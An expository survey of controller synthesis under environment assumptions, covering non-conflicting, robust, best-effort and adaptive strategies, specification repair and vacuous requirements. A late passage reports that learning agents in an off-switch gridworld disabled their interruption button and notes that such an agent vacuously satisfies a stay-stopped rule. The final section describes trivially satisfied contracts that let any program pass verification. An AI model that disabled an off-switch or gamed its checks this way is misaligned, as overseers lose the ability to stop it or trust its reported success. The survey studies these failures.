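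*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) relies instead on the other side's rationality. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the opponents might do and better in at least one case. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. The agent needs an admissible strategy that wins against all admissible strategies of the other players. If a caretaker wants the door to open infinitely often, a strategy that never opens it is sure to fail, so the courier can disregard that strategy.

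The courier's objective can then be GF *deliver* itself, rather than an implication it could satisfy by parking. According to *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015), if both players use strategies of this kind, both reach their objectives. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the rule to players who move at the same time, and argues that winning against admissible strategies is enough if the players are rational. But if only the courier has such a strategy, it may still obstruct the other player. For example, a courier with a hatch could deliver forever while blocking the door, without violating its own objective.

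| Approach | What the agent must do | What the designer presumes of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conflicting strategy | Always leave a way to meet the assumptions | It meets them whenever it can |
| Best-effort controller | Block the assumptions only where every correct controller would | It meets them whenever it can |
| Cooperative synthesis | Achieve the highest level available | It may help, but has no goals of its own |
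| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Work with any partner that meets its specification | It meets its own specification |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | Win against every admissible strategy | It has a known objective and pursues it rationally |

Majumdar and colleagues consider admissible play a stronger assumption than their own. A courier's designer may know that people use the door without knowing what they want or how well they plan, so the non-conflicting condition is easier to justify for a building full of strangers. If the same company is designing the component on the other side, that component's objective is already written down, and using it takes no extra work.

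### What the ban can and cannot achieve

Some agents are supposed to obstruct others, such as a guard robot that keeps intruders out of a storeroom. The ban doesn't usually prevent this, because it protects only what the designer has listed as an assumption, and no designer would assume that intruders get in infinitely often. The ban also allows temporary obstruction. For example, Ehlers and colleagues let their robot corner a moving obstacle as long as it eventually lets the obstacle leave.

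A conflict arises when a guarantee forces the agent to defeat an assumption. Suppose the courier must hold the door shut from the moment a fire alarm sounds, and nobody can reset the alarm. No courier can then meet the guarantee without defeating the assumption. The designer can add "or the alarm has sounded" to both the assumption and the guarantee, or accept the best-effort standard, which permits this behavior because every correct courier would do the same. Bloem and colleagues (2014) also accept that a designer may want the agent to force a violation if the environment is purely an adversary.

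A more serious weakness is that the condition only keeps it possible for the assumptions to hold. Consider a courier robot that stands in front of the door except at every thousandth step. Someone could open the door at those moments, so the strategy is non-conflicting, but few people would get through. The definition alone doesn't exclude this strategy, though the tools are unlikely to produce it, since the controllers of Ehlers and colleagues always include the shortest path from waiting to progress.

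Majumdar and colleagues give an example from their own maze. While the robot waits in the lower middle cell, the obstacle is supposed to continue to the upper right corner. But if the obstacle first has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery, the robot blocks its way, and each waits for the other forever. The algorithm couldn't account for the battery because the model didn't include it. A designer who knows about the battery can add it, but the ban was meant to make that kind of foresight unnecessary.

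*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) explicitly presumes that the agent's strategy doesn't affect which assumptions the environment keeps fulfilling, as long as the agent always leaves all of them possible. This is reasonable for a door on a timer but less so for people, who may stop coming if they find the door blocked 999 times out of 1,000.

The ban can also leave the designer with no controller. This happens whenever the environment's own moves can make the assumptions impossible to satisfy, since the agent then can't keep them satisfiable in every history. Ehlers and colleagues therefore also compute an ordinary controller, which runs until the play reaches a state from which a cooperative controller exists. They add that an environment that can make its own assumptions unsatisfiable usually indicates a mistake in the specification. Bloem and colleagues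 would accept a lower level of cooperation, and Majumdar and colleagues leave finding a "minimally violating" strategy to future work.

"Unrealizable" is sometimes the more useful result. In the case of the courier robot with the broken arm, the designer learns before deployment that the robot can't do its job. The result also makes more work for the designer, as the students who used Spectra found.

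The ban still allows a courier to do nothing by never accepting a parcel, since this leaves the door free. It also doesn't help when the agent isn't the cause of the problem. If the caretaker locks the door for good, a non-conflicting courier doesn't have to make any more deliveries, even to other offices whose doors are open. A designer could ask for an agent that never disables its assumptions and also meets as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. According to Krishna and colleagues, the straightforward way of combining these two requirements takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees.

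## The case for duties that remain when an assumption fails

If a caretaker permanently locks the door to one of the two offices a courier serves, the courier is allowed to stop delivering to both, even if it is forbidden to make the assumptions fail itself. Some researchers conclude that a contract is bad if it frees the agent from all its duties as soon as one assumption fails, whoever caused the failure.

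Bloem and colleagues make this case with their flight control system, which may stop serving every plane when the 101st arrives. They would prefer a controller that ignores the extra plane or responds a little more slowly. The controller might even handle far more than 100 planes without cutting service, as long as they don't all signal an emergency at once.

Defenders of the plain implication suggest that the designer add a guarantee for this case, but the designer would then need others for 110 planes, for a failed radar and so on. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, call this "an undue burden on the user". They want every synthesized system to fulfil its guarantees as well as it can, whatever the environment does. Researchers have defined "as well as it can" in several ways.

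### Counting what each side breaks

For safety properties, a tool can count the steps at which each side breaks its rules. In a 2009 paper, the same group measured robustness by the ratio of the two counts. Suppose again that two requests arrive together and the agent can grant only one. An agent that drops one request and carries on breaks its guarantee once for each breach by the environment, while an agent that ignores all later requests can break its guarantee any number of times after a single breach. Robust synthesis optimizes the worst-case ratio, so it rejects the second agent.

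A liveness property doesn't fail at any particular step, so Bloem and colleagues count broken properties instead. In their example, a scheduler serves five philosophers who share chopsticks, as in Purandare and Somenzi's model, so neighbors can't eat at the same time. The scheduler must eventually let every hungry philosopher eat and may not interrupt one who is still hungry. The assumption is that everyone who eats is eventually full. The table shows what happens if one philosopher breaks this assumption by staying hungry forever.

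| Scheduler | Philosophers who starve |
|---|---|
| Lets one philosopher eat at a time | 4 |
| Lets two eat, then waits for both to finish | 3 |
| Lets two eat, and replaces each one as soon as he or she is full | 2 |

All three schedulers satisfy the plain implication, but the one the synthesis tool returned leaves three philosophers to starve. To get the best one, a designer can add a second implication: if at least four of the five assumptions hold, at least three philosophers must always get to eat eventually, and the scheduler must keep all its safety guarantees. A longer list of such thresholds can distinguish schedulers that a single threshold cannot. With seven philosophers, two of whom never stop eating, a scheduler that lets two eat at a time leaves five to starve, while one that lets three eat at a time leaves only four.

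A robustness requirement of this kind is therefore still a list of implications, which a designer with enough time could write by hand. The tool generates the list automatically and looks for the strongest version that some agent can satisfy. This takes a lot of computation even without a ban on disabling assumptions, since Krishna and colleagues give a doubly exponential upper bound on the running time.

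These methods also optimize only for the worst case. If a hostile environment could prevent an agent from doing any better, an agent that doesn't try scores as well as one that does, even when the actual environment is mild. Bloem and colleagues argue that a bad worst case "should not be an excuse for not trying".

### Surviving a limited number of breaches

Ehlers and Topcu (2014) require an agent to do more than limit the damage when assumptions fail. In their method, a k-resilient agent meets all its guarantees as long as safety assumptions fail at most k times between periods without failures, each long enough for the agent to recover.

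Suppose the courier's designer assumes that the charging dock is free whenever the robot arrives. If the battery can cover two missed charges, the robot can be 2-resilient, meaning that it keeps working if people block the dock twice, and twice more once it has fully recharged. A third blocked visit before a full recharge strands it in the corridor. If tolerating more breaches of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, the tool shows all the best trade-offs.

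A k-resilient robot prepares for breaches during normal operation, for instance by charging before it has to. A less demanding method adds recovery transitions to a finished controller. These leave its normal behavior unchanged and let it continue after a breach if a way to do so happens to exist. Neither method defines what the robot should do once it is beyond recovery.

Another variant lets safety assumptions fail at any finite number of steps, with no limit set in advance, and allows the agent to break its own safety guarantees only finitely often. Any assumption failure could be the last, so the agent has to resume meeting its guarantees after each one.

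### Best-effort strategies

Sometimes no strategy is certain to succeed, but some are still clearly worse than others. Faella (2009) compared several criteria for choosing among them and favored dominance, which assume-admissible synthesis also uses. In *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) consider only environments that satisfy a specification E. A strategy is best-effort if no other dominates it by achieving the goal against all the same environments and at least one more. This definition concerns the agent's own goal, unlike D'Ippolito and colleagues' best-effort controllers, which protect the environment's assumptions.

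Suppose the courier has a single parcel and the goal F deliver. The courier knows only that the door cannot open while the courier is standing in front of it. The columns show four ways the people inside might behave.

| Robot's strategy | They open the door anyway | They open only after a knock | They open only if nobody knocks | They never open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park in front of the door | fails | fails | fails | fails |
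| Wait beside it silently | delivers | fails | delivers | fails |
| Knock, then wait beside it | delivers | delivers | fails | fails |

Both ways of waiting dominate parking. Neither dominates the other, because we don't know whether knocking will help or annoy the people inside. Both are best-effort, because if a robot departs from either one before the parcel is delivered, the people inside might be ones who open the door only to a robot that follows it.

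Damm and Finkbeiner (2014) look for a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as every other strategy against every environment. The courier has no dominant strategy because of the disagreement over knocking. Where dominant strategies exist, they are useful for systems with several components, because a tool can synthesize the components one at a time for safety properties.

Best-effort strategies always exist, as Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved in 2021. If some strategy is certain to succeed, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that are certain to succeed. A tool can compute one by solving three games:

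1. Find the states from which the agent can achieve its goal against every environment that keeps to E.
2. Find the states from which the environment can still keep to E, and discard the others.
3. Within the remaining states, find a strategy that achieves the goal if the environment cooperates.

The agent follows the strategy from the first game wherever success is certain, and the one from the third everywhere else. The worst-case time is doubly exponential, as for ordinary synthesis. De Giacomo and colleagues tested three implementations, and the best outperformed leading tools that look only for strategies certain to succeed. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) concludes that a tool can feasibly return a best-effort strategy where it would otherwise report "unrealizable".

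If the goal is the implication GF open → GF deliver, parking in front of the door is certain to achieve it, so parking counts as best-effort. For the duty to deliver to remain when the assumption fails, the designer has to make delivery itself the goal and leave the doubtful claim about the door out of E.

Even then, the standard is lenient. If the door is open and the robot can deliver at once, it must not risk losing the chance. But a robot that parks for a thousand steps before moving aside also counts as best-effort, because people might open the door only if it does so.

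### Why a broken liveness assumption never shows

An agent can detect when a safety assumption fails, as when the 101st plane arrives, and switch to a fallback plan. It cannot detect a failure of the assumption GF open, because whatever the door has done so far, it may still open infinitely often or never open again. A monitor, a program that watches a running system and reports whether a property has held so far, can therefore never confirm or refute this assumption.

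An agent that is robust to broken liveness assumptions must therefore keep trying to meet its guarantees without ever knowing whether the assumptions hold. Bloem and colleagues add that the agent generally can't give up a safety guarantee when a liveness assumption seems to have failed, because the assumption could still come true afterward.

An engineer could use a timeout and treat the door as permanently shut after an hour, but this is a stronger assumption, and a door that opens only in the mornings would violate it.

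### Learning which assumptions hold

Krishna and colleagues propose a monitor that gives a changing estimate instead of a verdict, and an agent that adapts to the estimate. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot must visit every room infinitely often, provided that every door opens infinitely often. If one door never opens, the plain implication lets the robot stop cleaning. Earlier robust strategies may not help, because they allow for doors that open while the robot is far away and close as it arrives. The robot can't reach any room through such doors, so these strategies don't have to make it try.

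A second example shows that planning for a hostile environment can make an agent perform worse in an ordinary one. In each round of a repeated penny game, Eve shows heads or tails, and Adam, who sees her choice, shows a side of his own penny or sits out. Eve must match Adam infinitely often on heads and infinitely often on tails, assuming that he shows each side infinitely often.

In every winning strategy, Eve eventually shows heads until Adam matches it, then tails until he matches that, and so on. If Adam never shows heads again, she eventually shows heads forever and misses every match she could have had on tails. But if she keeps switching before he matches her, a hostile Adam can show the opposite side every time, which fulfils both assumptions without ever matching her. So no fixed strategy suits both a hostile Adam and one who has merely stopped showing heads.

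Krishna and colleagues therefore compute a library in advance, with one strategy for each subset of the assumptions, so three doors give eight strategies. Each strategy secures as many guarantees as possible when only the doors in its subset keep opening. Each is also non-conflicting, meaning that the robot never blocks a door permanently. The algorithm tries the largest sets of guarantees first and, for each, the smallest sets of assumptions. The robot can achieve with more working doors anything it can achieve with fewer, so the first strategy the algorithm finds for a state and a subset is the best one. The running time is exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, rather than doubly exponential.

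At run time, one monitor watches each door. It keeps a score w, which starts at 1, and a decay rate α:

- If the door is open, w returns to 1, and the monitor multiplies α by a fixed factor λ below 1.
- If the door is shut, the monitor multiplies w by 1 − α.

In the experiments, α started at 0.5 and λ was 0.9. Three shut steps at the start reduce the score to 0.125. After the door has been open at 20 steps, α is about 0.06, and three shut steps reduce the score only to 0.83. The more often the door has opened, the less each shut step lowers the score. If the door keeps opening and the gaps have some upper bound, the score approaches 1, even if the monitor isn't given the bound. If the door stops opening, α stops shrinking and the score falls towards 0. This doesn't contradict the limit on monitoring, because the score never becomes final.

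At each step, the robot converts the scores into a probability for each subset of doors and uses these probabilities to draw a strategy from the library. A subset gets a high probability if every door in it has a high score and every other door has a low one. For example, suppose that at step 1,000 one of two doors has a score of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Under the formulas, the probability that only the first door will keep opening is about 0.86, and the probability that both will is 0.11. The other two possibilities get about 0.01 each.

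Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the robot's choices converge on the strategy for the doors that actually keep opening. Their proof relies on the premises that a robot which never permanently blocks a door doesn't affect which doors keep opening, and that, for any fixed robot strategy, the gaps between openings have an upper bound.

The premises exclude the Adam who always shows the opposite side. A designer who relies on this theorem therefore loses the protection against hostile environments that ordinary synthesis provides. The theorem also allows early mistakes. If the robot takes a one-way lift to the basement while its estimates are still poor, it only has to do the best it can from there.

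Their tool, Grace, implements the method. They compared Grace with their own implementation of the direct combination of robust and non-conflicting strategies. The last column gives the average number of steps over 100 simulated runs before the probability of the right strategy rose above 0.99 and stayed there.

| Benchmark | Assumptions and guarantees | Grace | Direct combination | Steps to settle |
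|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2 of each | 7 s | 1 s | 193 |
| Lift | 2 of each | 6 s | 2 s | 97 |
| Lift | 3 of each | 275 s | 390 s | 198 |
| Scheduler | 2 of each | 7 s | 13 s | 124 |
| Scheduler | 3 of each | 2,787 s | over 3,600 s | 274 |

Grace was faster on 8 of the 12 benchmarks, and its advantage grew with size. But no benchmark had more than 54 states or three assumptions, and going from two to three of each made the lift problem 44 times slower. A building with ten doors would need a library of 1,024 strategies. The simulated environments also eventually settled into fixed behavior, as the theorem requires, so the results don't show how the robot would perform around people who change their habits.

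### Repairing the specification after a breach

The library covers only cases where listed liveness assumptions fail. When a safety assumption turns out to be wrong, another option is to rewrite the specification while the agent runs. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for shields. A shield is a program that checks each action a learned agent proposes and replaces those that would violate a formal specification.

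One of their tests involves a pump in a mine. The agent must turn the pump on when the water is high and off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules conflict and the specification no longer determines what the shield should do. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A checker notices the breach and pauses the agent.
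2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool tests whether the specification is still realizable.
4. If it isn't, the learning program also weakens the guarantees, using the environment behavior that defeats them.
5. The tool computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

In the mine, the rule about water becomes "turn the pump on when the water is high and there is no methane". Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable, that it allows the observed events, and that the repair only weakens the original assumptions and guarantees.

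With the adaptive shield, the agent complied with the repaired rules throughout the test and earned an average reward of −765. A fixed controller synthesized from the repaired rules also complied but earned −1,018. An agent without a shield earned −672 but did not comply.

In the Atari game *Seaquest*, once a submarine's oxygen fell to a threshold, it ran out twice as fast as the specification assumed. A shield that kept the old assumption failed, and its agent scored 0. The adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out, and its agent scored 59, compared with 76 for an agent whose shield had the correct oxygen rule from the start. The adaptive shield keeps the liveness goals achievable but doesn't enforce them, so an agent that has learned badly could stay safe forever without reaching any of them.

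When an assumption is breached, there are usually several possible repairs, and some are useless. For example, replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets all the formal conditions. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) examines how to choose a repair. In one of its examples, an arbiter controls access to a bus that a third party can lock. The arbiter must never grant access during a lock, and its designer assumed that nobody would ever lock the bus. After the first lock, an earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock, so the new arbiter ignored locks entirely. A better repair assumes only that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, which lets the arbiter keep all its guarantees by waiting until the bus is unlocked.

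Deleting rules also works badly in the mine. If the repair removes the rule about methane, the synthesized controller runs the pump all the time, and if it removes the rule about water, the controller never runs the pump. Georgescu and colleagues weakened rules instead, and found repairs that kept all the original guarantees in their case studies.

One approach is to choose, among repairs with equivalent guarantees, the one that weakens the assumptions least. This reverses the usual preference for the weakest assumptions that suffice. A single breach reveals little about the environment, so a larger weakening relies on a guess about what else might happen. If that guess is wrong, the next breach may force a further weakening that loses a guarantee that a different first repair would have preserved.

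Logic can't always decide between repairs. One repair may sacrifice the rule about water and another the rule about methane, and neither rule is logically stronger than the other. A person who knows that methane explodes will keep the methane rule, but the formulas don't contain this information. Georgescu and colleagues therefore keep both repairs and leave the decision to someone who knows the mine.

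### What the fallback itself assumes

One objection is that every fallback has its own assumptions. A k-resilient agent needs periods without violations. Methods that tolerate breaches of safety assumptions still need the liveness assumptions to hold. Krishna and colleagues' robot needs doors with bounded gaps.

The repaired mine controller shows how serious this can be. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted high water always to clear eventually, which no controller can ensure if methane never goes away. They therefore added the assumption

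GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane)

which means that two consecutive steps are free of methane infinitely often. The original assumptions allowed methane to stay forever, so in this respect the fallback assumes more than the original specification did. It is also a liveness assumption, so the checker can never find it broken. If the methane never clears, the water stays high and no further repair begins.

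A repair can also give the agent a new way to violate its assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues consider a second way to repair the arbiter's specification, which is to assume that the bus is unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access. This keeps every guarantee in the specification. But if someone locks the bus permanently while a request is waiting, the arbiter can satisfy the plain implication only by granting access during the lock, which violates the new assumption.

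Supporters of fallbacks can reply that a weaker assumption is still worth having. More buses meet the condition of being unlocked infinitely often than the condition of never being locked, so the repaired arbiter has duties in more situations than the original. The 2025 paper adds that the realizability check makes the extra assumption explicit. The engineers in the mine can read the methane formula and decide whether their ventilation makes it true.

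Some duties need no assumption about the environment. The agent controls the pump, so it can always turn it off when there is methane, whatever happens to the water. A designer can put such duties at the bottom of the list, below those that depend on the environment. Best-effort strategies do not guarantee an outcome, so they need no assumption that success is possible.

When an agent can't be sure of meeting its guarantees, it may still be able to alert a human operator. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Li and others for aircraft autopilots and driver assistance. The controller compares the environment's behavior with a strategy that would defeat the controller, and alerts the operator a set number of steps before a failure could occur. If the environment departs from that strategy, the controller raises no alarm. This works only where an operator can take over in time.

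## Whether a requirement that never comes into play is a fault

Suppose the courier's designer adds a rule that whenever the battery is low, the robot must eventually return to its charging dock:

G(low → F dock)

One robot charges so early that its battery never runs low, so the low-battery rule passes vacuously. A tester could object that nobody knows what this robot would do with a low battery. Its owner could reply that a robot that never runs low is better than one that runs low every day and always gets back to the dock. Some of the vacuous passes that model-checking engineers dismissed came only from the wording of a formula, but here the wording is fine and the dispute is about the robot itself.

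Researchers who study testing tend to agree with the tester. Ball and Kupferman (2008), in *Vacuity in Testing*, call a pass strongly vacuous if part of the specification plays no role in any behavior of the system, and weakly vacuous if it plays no role in the tests run so far. A weakly vacuous pass means either that the pass is also strongly vacuous or that the engineer needs more tests. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, don't consider a run a useful test if it never meets the requirement's precondition. In one of their examples, if a car exceeds a speed of 100 in the first 40 seconds, its engine speed must stay above 3,000 for the first 30. A slow drive satisfies this requirement whatever the engine does. Their tool reports such runs so that engineers don't gain confidence from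 a long series of them.

Some triggers, however, are situations that an agent should avoid. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) uses a supervisor that checks a learning agent's actions against a set of norms. If every available action breaks some norm, the supervisor can recommend the ones that break the norms least, but it would be better for the agent never to get into that position. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), one of Neufeld's later agents committed violations in deadlocks that it could have avoided.

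### Untested, forced and avoided requirements

A requirement may never come into play for several reasons, which call for different responses.

| Status | Why the trigger never occurred | Example with the battery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | The tests so far didn't produce it | Every test started with a full battery and lasted ten minutes |
| Forced | No successful agent could produce it | The model gives the robot a battery that never runs down |
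| Avoided | The agent could have produced it and still succeeded, but didn't | The robot charges early |

A requirement can be both avoided and untested, as with the robot that charges early.

*Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, 2007) studies model-checking properties that pass for every controller because of how the environment is modelled. In its example, a traffic light must eventually turn green whenever a car trips a sensor. If a mistake in the environment model keeps the sensor off, every controller passes. The sensor might instead depend on a flag that this controller never sets. An ordinary vacuity check gives the same result in both cases, although the fault lies in the environment model in the first and in the controller in the second. To tell them apart, Chechik and colleagues remove the controller's rules and check the property against the environment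 alone. When they applied this method to a published model of TCAS II, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they found that several essential properties held whatever the aircraft's software did, because the environment model was too simple.

A forced pass can also come from data. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 clauses meant to restrict access and found 12 that applied to no request. One covered "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data were unregistered. This clause will start to apply as soon as one registers. In a separate trial, six clauses used informal names that didn't match the system's own, such as "create" where the system had only two more specific actions. Those clauses won't apply to anything until someone corrects the names. All of them had passed the standard check, which tests only that a clause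 doesn't block a request the system should grant.

### Two routes across a frozen lake

Lorenzo Bacchiani's *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* measures how often learned agents leave a requirement idle, and whether they had to. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error from rewards. In the standard test problem FrozenLake, it must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani's version also has an activation square, and an agent that enters it must later visit a reset square:

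F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Episodes have a fixed maximum length, so "eventually" means before the episode ends.

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through the activation square and then the reset square, and the other avoids the activation square. Both earn the same reward and satisfy the formula. To tell them apart, Bacchiani uses the polarity replacement from vacuity detection, replacing *reset* with false. The last clause becomes G ¬act, which only the route that avoids the activation square satisfies.

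The vacuity score of a policy π extends this test to many episodes:

V(π) = 1 − Pr(the formula with the replacement fails | the original formula holds)

The vacuity score is the share of successful episodes in which the agent would have succeeded even if a reset had been impossible. An agent that activates and resets in one successful episode out of four has a score of 0.75. An agent that never succeeds has no score. In a 9-by-9 grid game with bombs, for example, two of the three reward schemes produced no successful policy in 28 runs each, so vacuity could not be measured for them.

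A high score alone doesn't show whether the agent had a choice. Bacchiani also computes an environmental floor, the lowest score that any policy can achieve while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. These environments are small enough to calculate the floor exactly, for instance with a binary search that solves a linear program at each step. If both the score and the floor are 1, the vacuity was unavoidable in that environment. If the score is 1 and the floor is 0, the agent could have succeeded just as reliably while exercising the requirement every time. The floor for the reset clause is 0.

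### What the learners did

Bacchiani trained FrozenLake agents under three reward schemes, with 50 random seeds for each. The task reward does not depend on the formula. The sparse reward is given only at the end of an episode, if the agent has satisfied the formula. The shaped reward adds intermediate rewards as the agent gets closer to satisfying it. Bacchiani then compared each policy's vacuity score with the average score of the other learned policies that performed about equally well.

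| Reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |

Under the sparse reward, 44 of the 50 policies left the reset clause untriggered more often than their peers did. Yet the sparse and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, so neither rewards an agent for avoiding the clause. Training must therefore have led to different choices among equally good routes. This is plausibly because an exploring agent that enters the activation square earns the sparse reward only if it also happens to find the reset square, so its early successes would come mostly from routes that avoid both squares.

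This is the study's only clear case of vacuity that the learner chose. In Taxi, another standard problem, the taxi must revisit a certain location after a maintenance warning. All 15 policies, five for each reward, delivered the passenger without setting off the warning. Bacchiani classes this as invariance, meaning that the requirement plays the same role under every reward. The label covers both triggers that no successful agent can reach and triggers that any agent can avoid without doing worse. Bacchiani gives no floor for the taxi, so the result doesn't show which kind of trigger the warning is.

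In an office task, agents had to collect coffee and mail in either order. Each order went unused in about half of the policies, regardless of the reward. This vacuity is harmless because the formula was meant to allow either order.

The audit also covered an off-switch task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). As *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes it, one square on the agent's route has a 50% chance of freezing the agent in each episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if uninterrupted, while the detour takes 12 steps and always scores 38. Bacchiani's formula requires the agent to reach the goal and never press the button. With the task reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed it. With the sparse and shaped rewards, none of 100 did, and they satisfied the formula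 in half of their episodes, the most any agent can achieve. Bacchiani treats this as a conflict between the reward and the specification, not as vacuity. The reward and the formula favor different policies, so there are no policies with equal success and equal reward whose vacuity scores could be compared.

All these environments are small enough for exact calculation. For larger ones, an engineer would have to estimate the scores and floors from samples, so the classifications would be statistical claims.

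### Why weakening a clause and retraining often proves little

Bacchiani proves that weakening the reset clause, retraining the agent and comparing the policies is often an invalid test of whether the clause influenced training.

Suppose every episode that satisfies a strong formula also satisfies a weak one. If some policy is certain to satisfy the strong formula, it is also certain to satisfy the weak one. The sparse reward is highest for a policy that is certain to succeed, so this policy is optimal whether training uses the strong formula or the weak one.

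The argument for the shaped reward takes one more step. Each payment along the way is the change in a quantity Φ that measures closeness to success. Over an episode of H steps, these payments add up to Φ(H) − Φ(0), because everything in between cancels out. The agent can't influence Φ(0), and Φ(H) has one value for success and a lower one for failure. The expected total is therefore

c + k · Pr(success)

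where c and k are constants and k is positive. The policies that maximize this are the ones most likely to succeed, just as with the sparse reward.

On the lake, removing the reset clause leaves F goal ∧ G ¬hole. Both eight-move routes are optimal before and after the change. If an agent took the activation route in the first run and avoided it in the second, it might just have broken the tie differently. A route that activates and never resets would be optimal only after the change, but the new reward would not make the agent prefer it.

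The theorem applies only if some policy is certain to satisfy the strong formula. In the off-switch task, no agent can satisfy it with a probability above 50%, so the theorem does not apply. Without the rule about the button, an agent can reach the goal every time by pressing the button, so the two versions of the task have different optimal policies. Retraining would therefore be a fair test of whether the rule matters.

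Many weakenings fail for the simpler reason that they erase more than the part being replaced. Replacing *reset* with true and replacing *act* with false both erase the whole reset clause, so the experiment couldn't show which part had mattered. Bacchiani screened 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications for problems of this kind, and only 631 passed.

One can avoid this problem by comparing two objectives that no policy can satisfy together. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to enter the activation square on their way to the goal and 50 to stay out of it. Every agent learned its own objective, and the two groups' movement patterns differed far more than chance would explain. This shows that a formula can steer training when it supplies the reward, but not whether the reset clause did so in the original experiment.

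### When avoiding the trigger is harmless

Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer a policy that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards one, and to add tests that force the trigger to occur. The extra tests are a good idea, but whether the preference is too depends on the trigger. For the battery rule, it would favor a robot that lets its battery run low. An engineer can test what a robot does with a low battery without choosing one that runs its battery down on purpose.

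Avoidance is harmless only while it remains possible. As long as the avoiding route across the lake stays open and every move goes where the agent intends, an agent that has learned that route doesn't need to know how to reset. If the ice becomes slippery, the agent may slide onto the activation square and have to reset, which it has hardly practiced. Even if this happens in only one episode in 1,000, the chance of it happening at least once is 63% in 1,000 episodes and above 99% in 5,000. The courier's battery will also age and eventually run low sooner than the robot expects. The robot is right to charge early, but its owner still needs to know that it can get back to the dock on a low battery.

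Avoidance can also defeat the purpose of a rule. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and gives the example of a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late and then speeds, which vacuously satisfies the rule "if you are not late, don't speed". Alcaraz contrasts this with a car that may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. If an obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route, the car does nothing wrong by using the exception.

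To separate such cases, Alcaraz holds an agent responsible if it chose an action that made the rule more likely to lapse than another available action would have. By this test alone, the robot that charges early would also be responsible, since it is the reason its battery rule never applies. But Alcaraz's definition of norm avoidance also requires that the agent then do what the rule was meant to prevent. The tram meets this condition by speeding, while the robot doesn't because it never gets stranded. In six small scenarios built to test these distinctions, an agent that only maximized reward behaved as intended in one, and the best of Alcaraz's three methods did so in all six.

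The off-switch shows why the designer's purpose matters. Suppose the designer had written only that the agent must stay stopped once someone interrupts it:

G(interrupt → G stopped)

An agent that disables the switch satisfies this rule because nobody can then interrupt it, but the switch exists to let people stop the agent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses the same task, defines safe behavior as remaining indifferent to interruptions and neither disabling nor avoiding the switch. The courier robot that never accepts a parcel is a similar case, since its purpose is to accept parcels.

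### What evidence would decide a case

If a requirement has never come into play, an engineer can first find out whether any successful agent could trigger it, using the environmental floor or the check by Chechik and colleagues. If none could, more training or testing in the same model won't help. The engineer should instead compare the model with the real environment, for example by checking whether real batteries run down.

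If the trigger is possible, the most direct evidence comes from putting the agent in the triggered state and watching what it does. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses this approach for duties that arise only after an agent has broken another duty. In one example, an agent should head for a checkpoint, but if it slips towards a playground, it should return to the start and try again. The check forces the agent towards the playground and then verifies that the second duty holds from there.

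Even after a million episodes in which the battery never ran low, an engineer can't tell how often the robot would fail to return with a low one. If the engineer instead starts the robot with a low battery in 300 independent trials and it reaches the dock every time, the failure rate is probably below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The trials have to resemble the situations in which the battery would run low, because a robot that succeeds when it starts next to the dock may still be unable to get back from the far end of the corridor.

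## What "verified" shows when a model wrote the specification or the check

So far, a designer who knew what the courier robot was for has written its specification. Language models now often write the specification, along with the program and its proof, or write the test that decides whether an agent has finished a task. The verifier is as reliable as before, but it checks only whether the program meets the specification. Many evaluations still count every accepted program as a success. Critics reply that acceptance shows little until someone has checked what the specification requires.

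### Contracts that any program satisfies

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus check a function against a contract. The precondition P states which inputs the function must handle, and the postcondition Q states what must be true of the output. For a program C, the verifier tries to prove

{P} C {Q}

which means that if an input satisfies P and C terminates, the output satisfies Q. This is a conditional guarantee, with P as an assumption about whoever calls the function.

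Suppose a function should return a shortest list from a non-empty collection of lists. If the precondition requires the collection to be both empty and non-empty, no input satisfies it, so every program passes. Every program also passes if the postcondition requires only that the result's length be at least zero.

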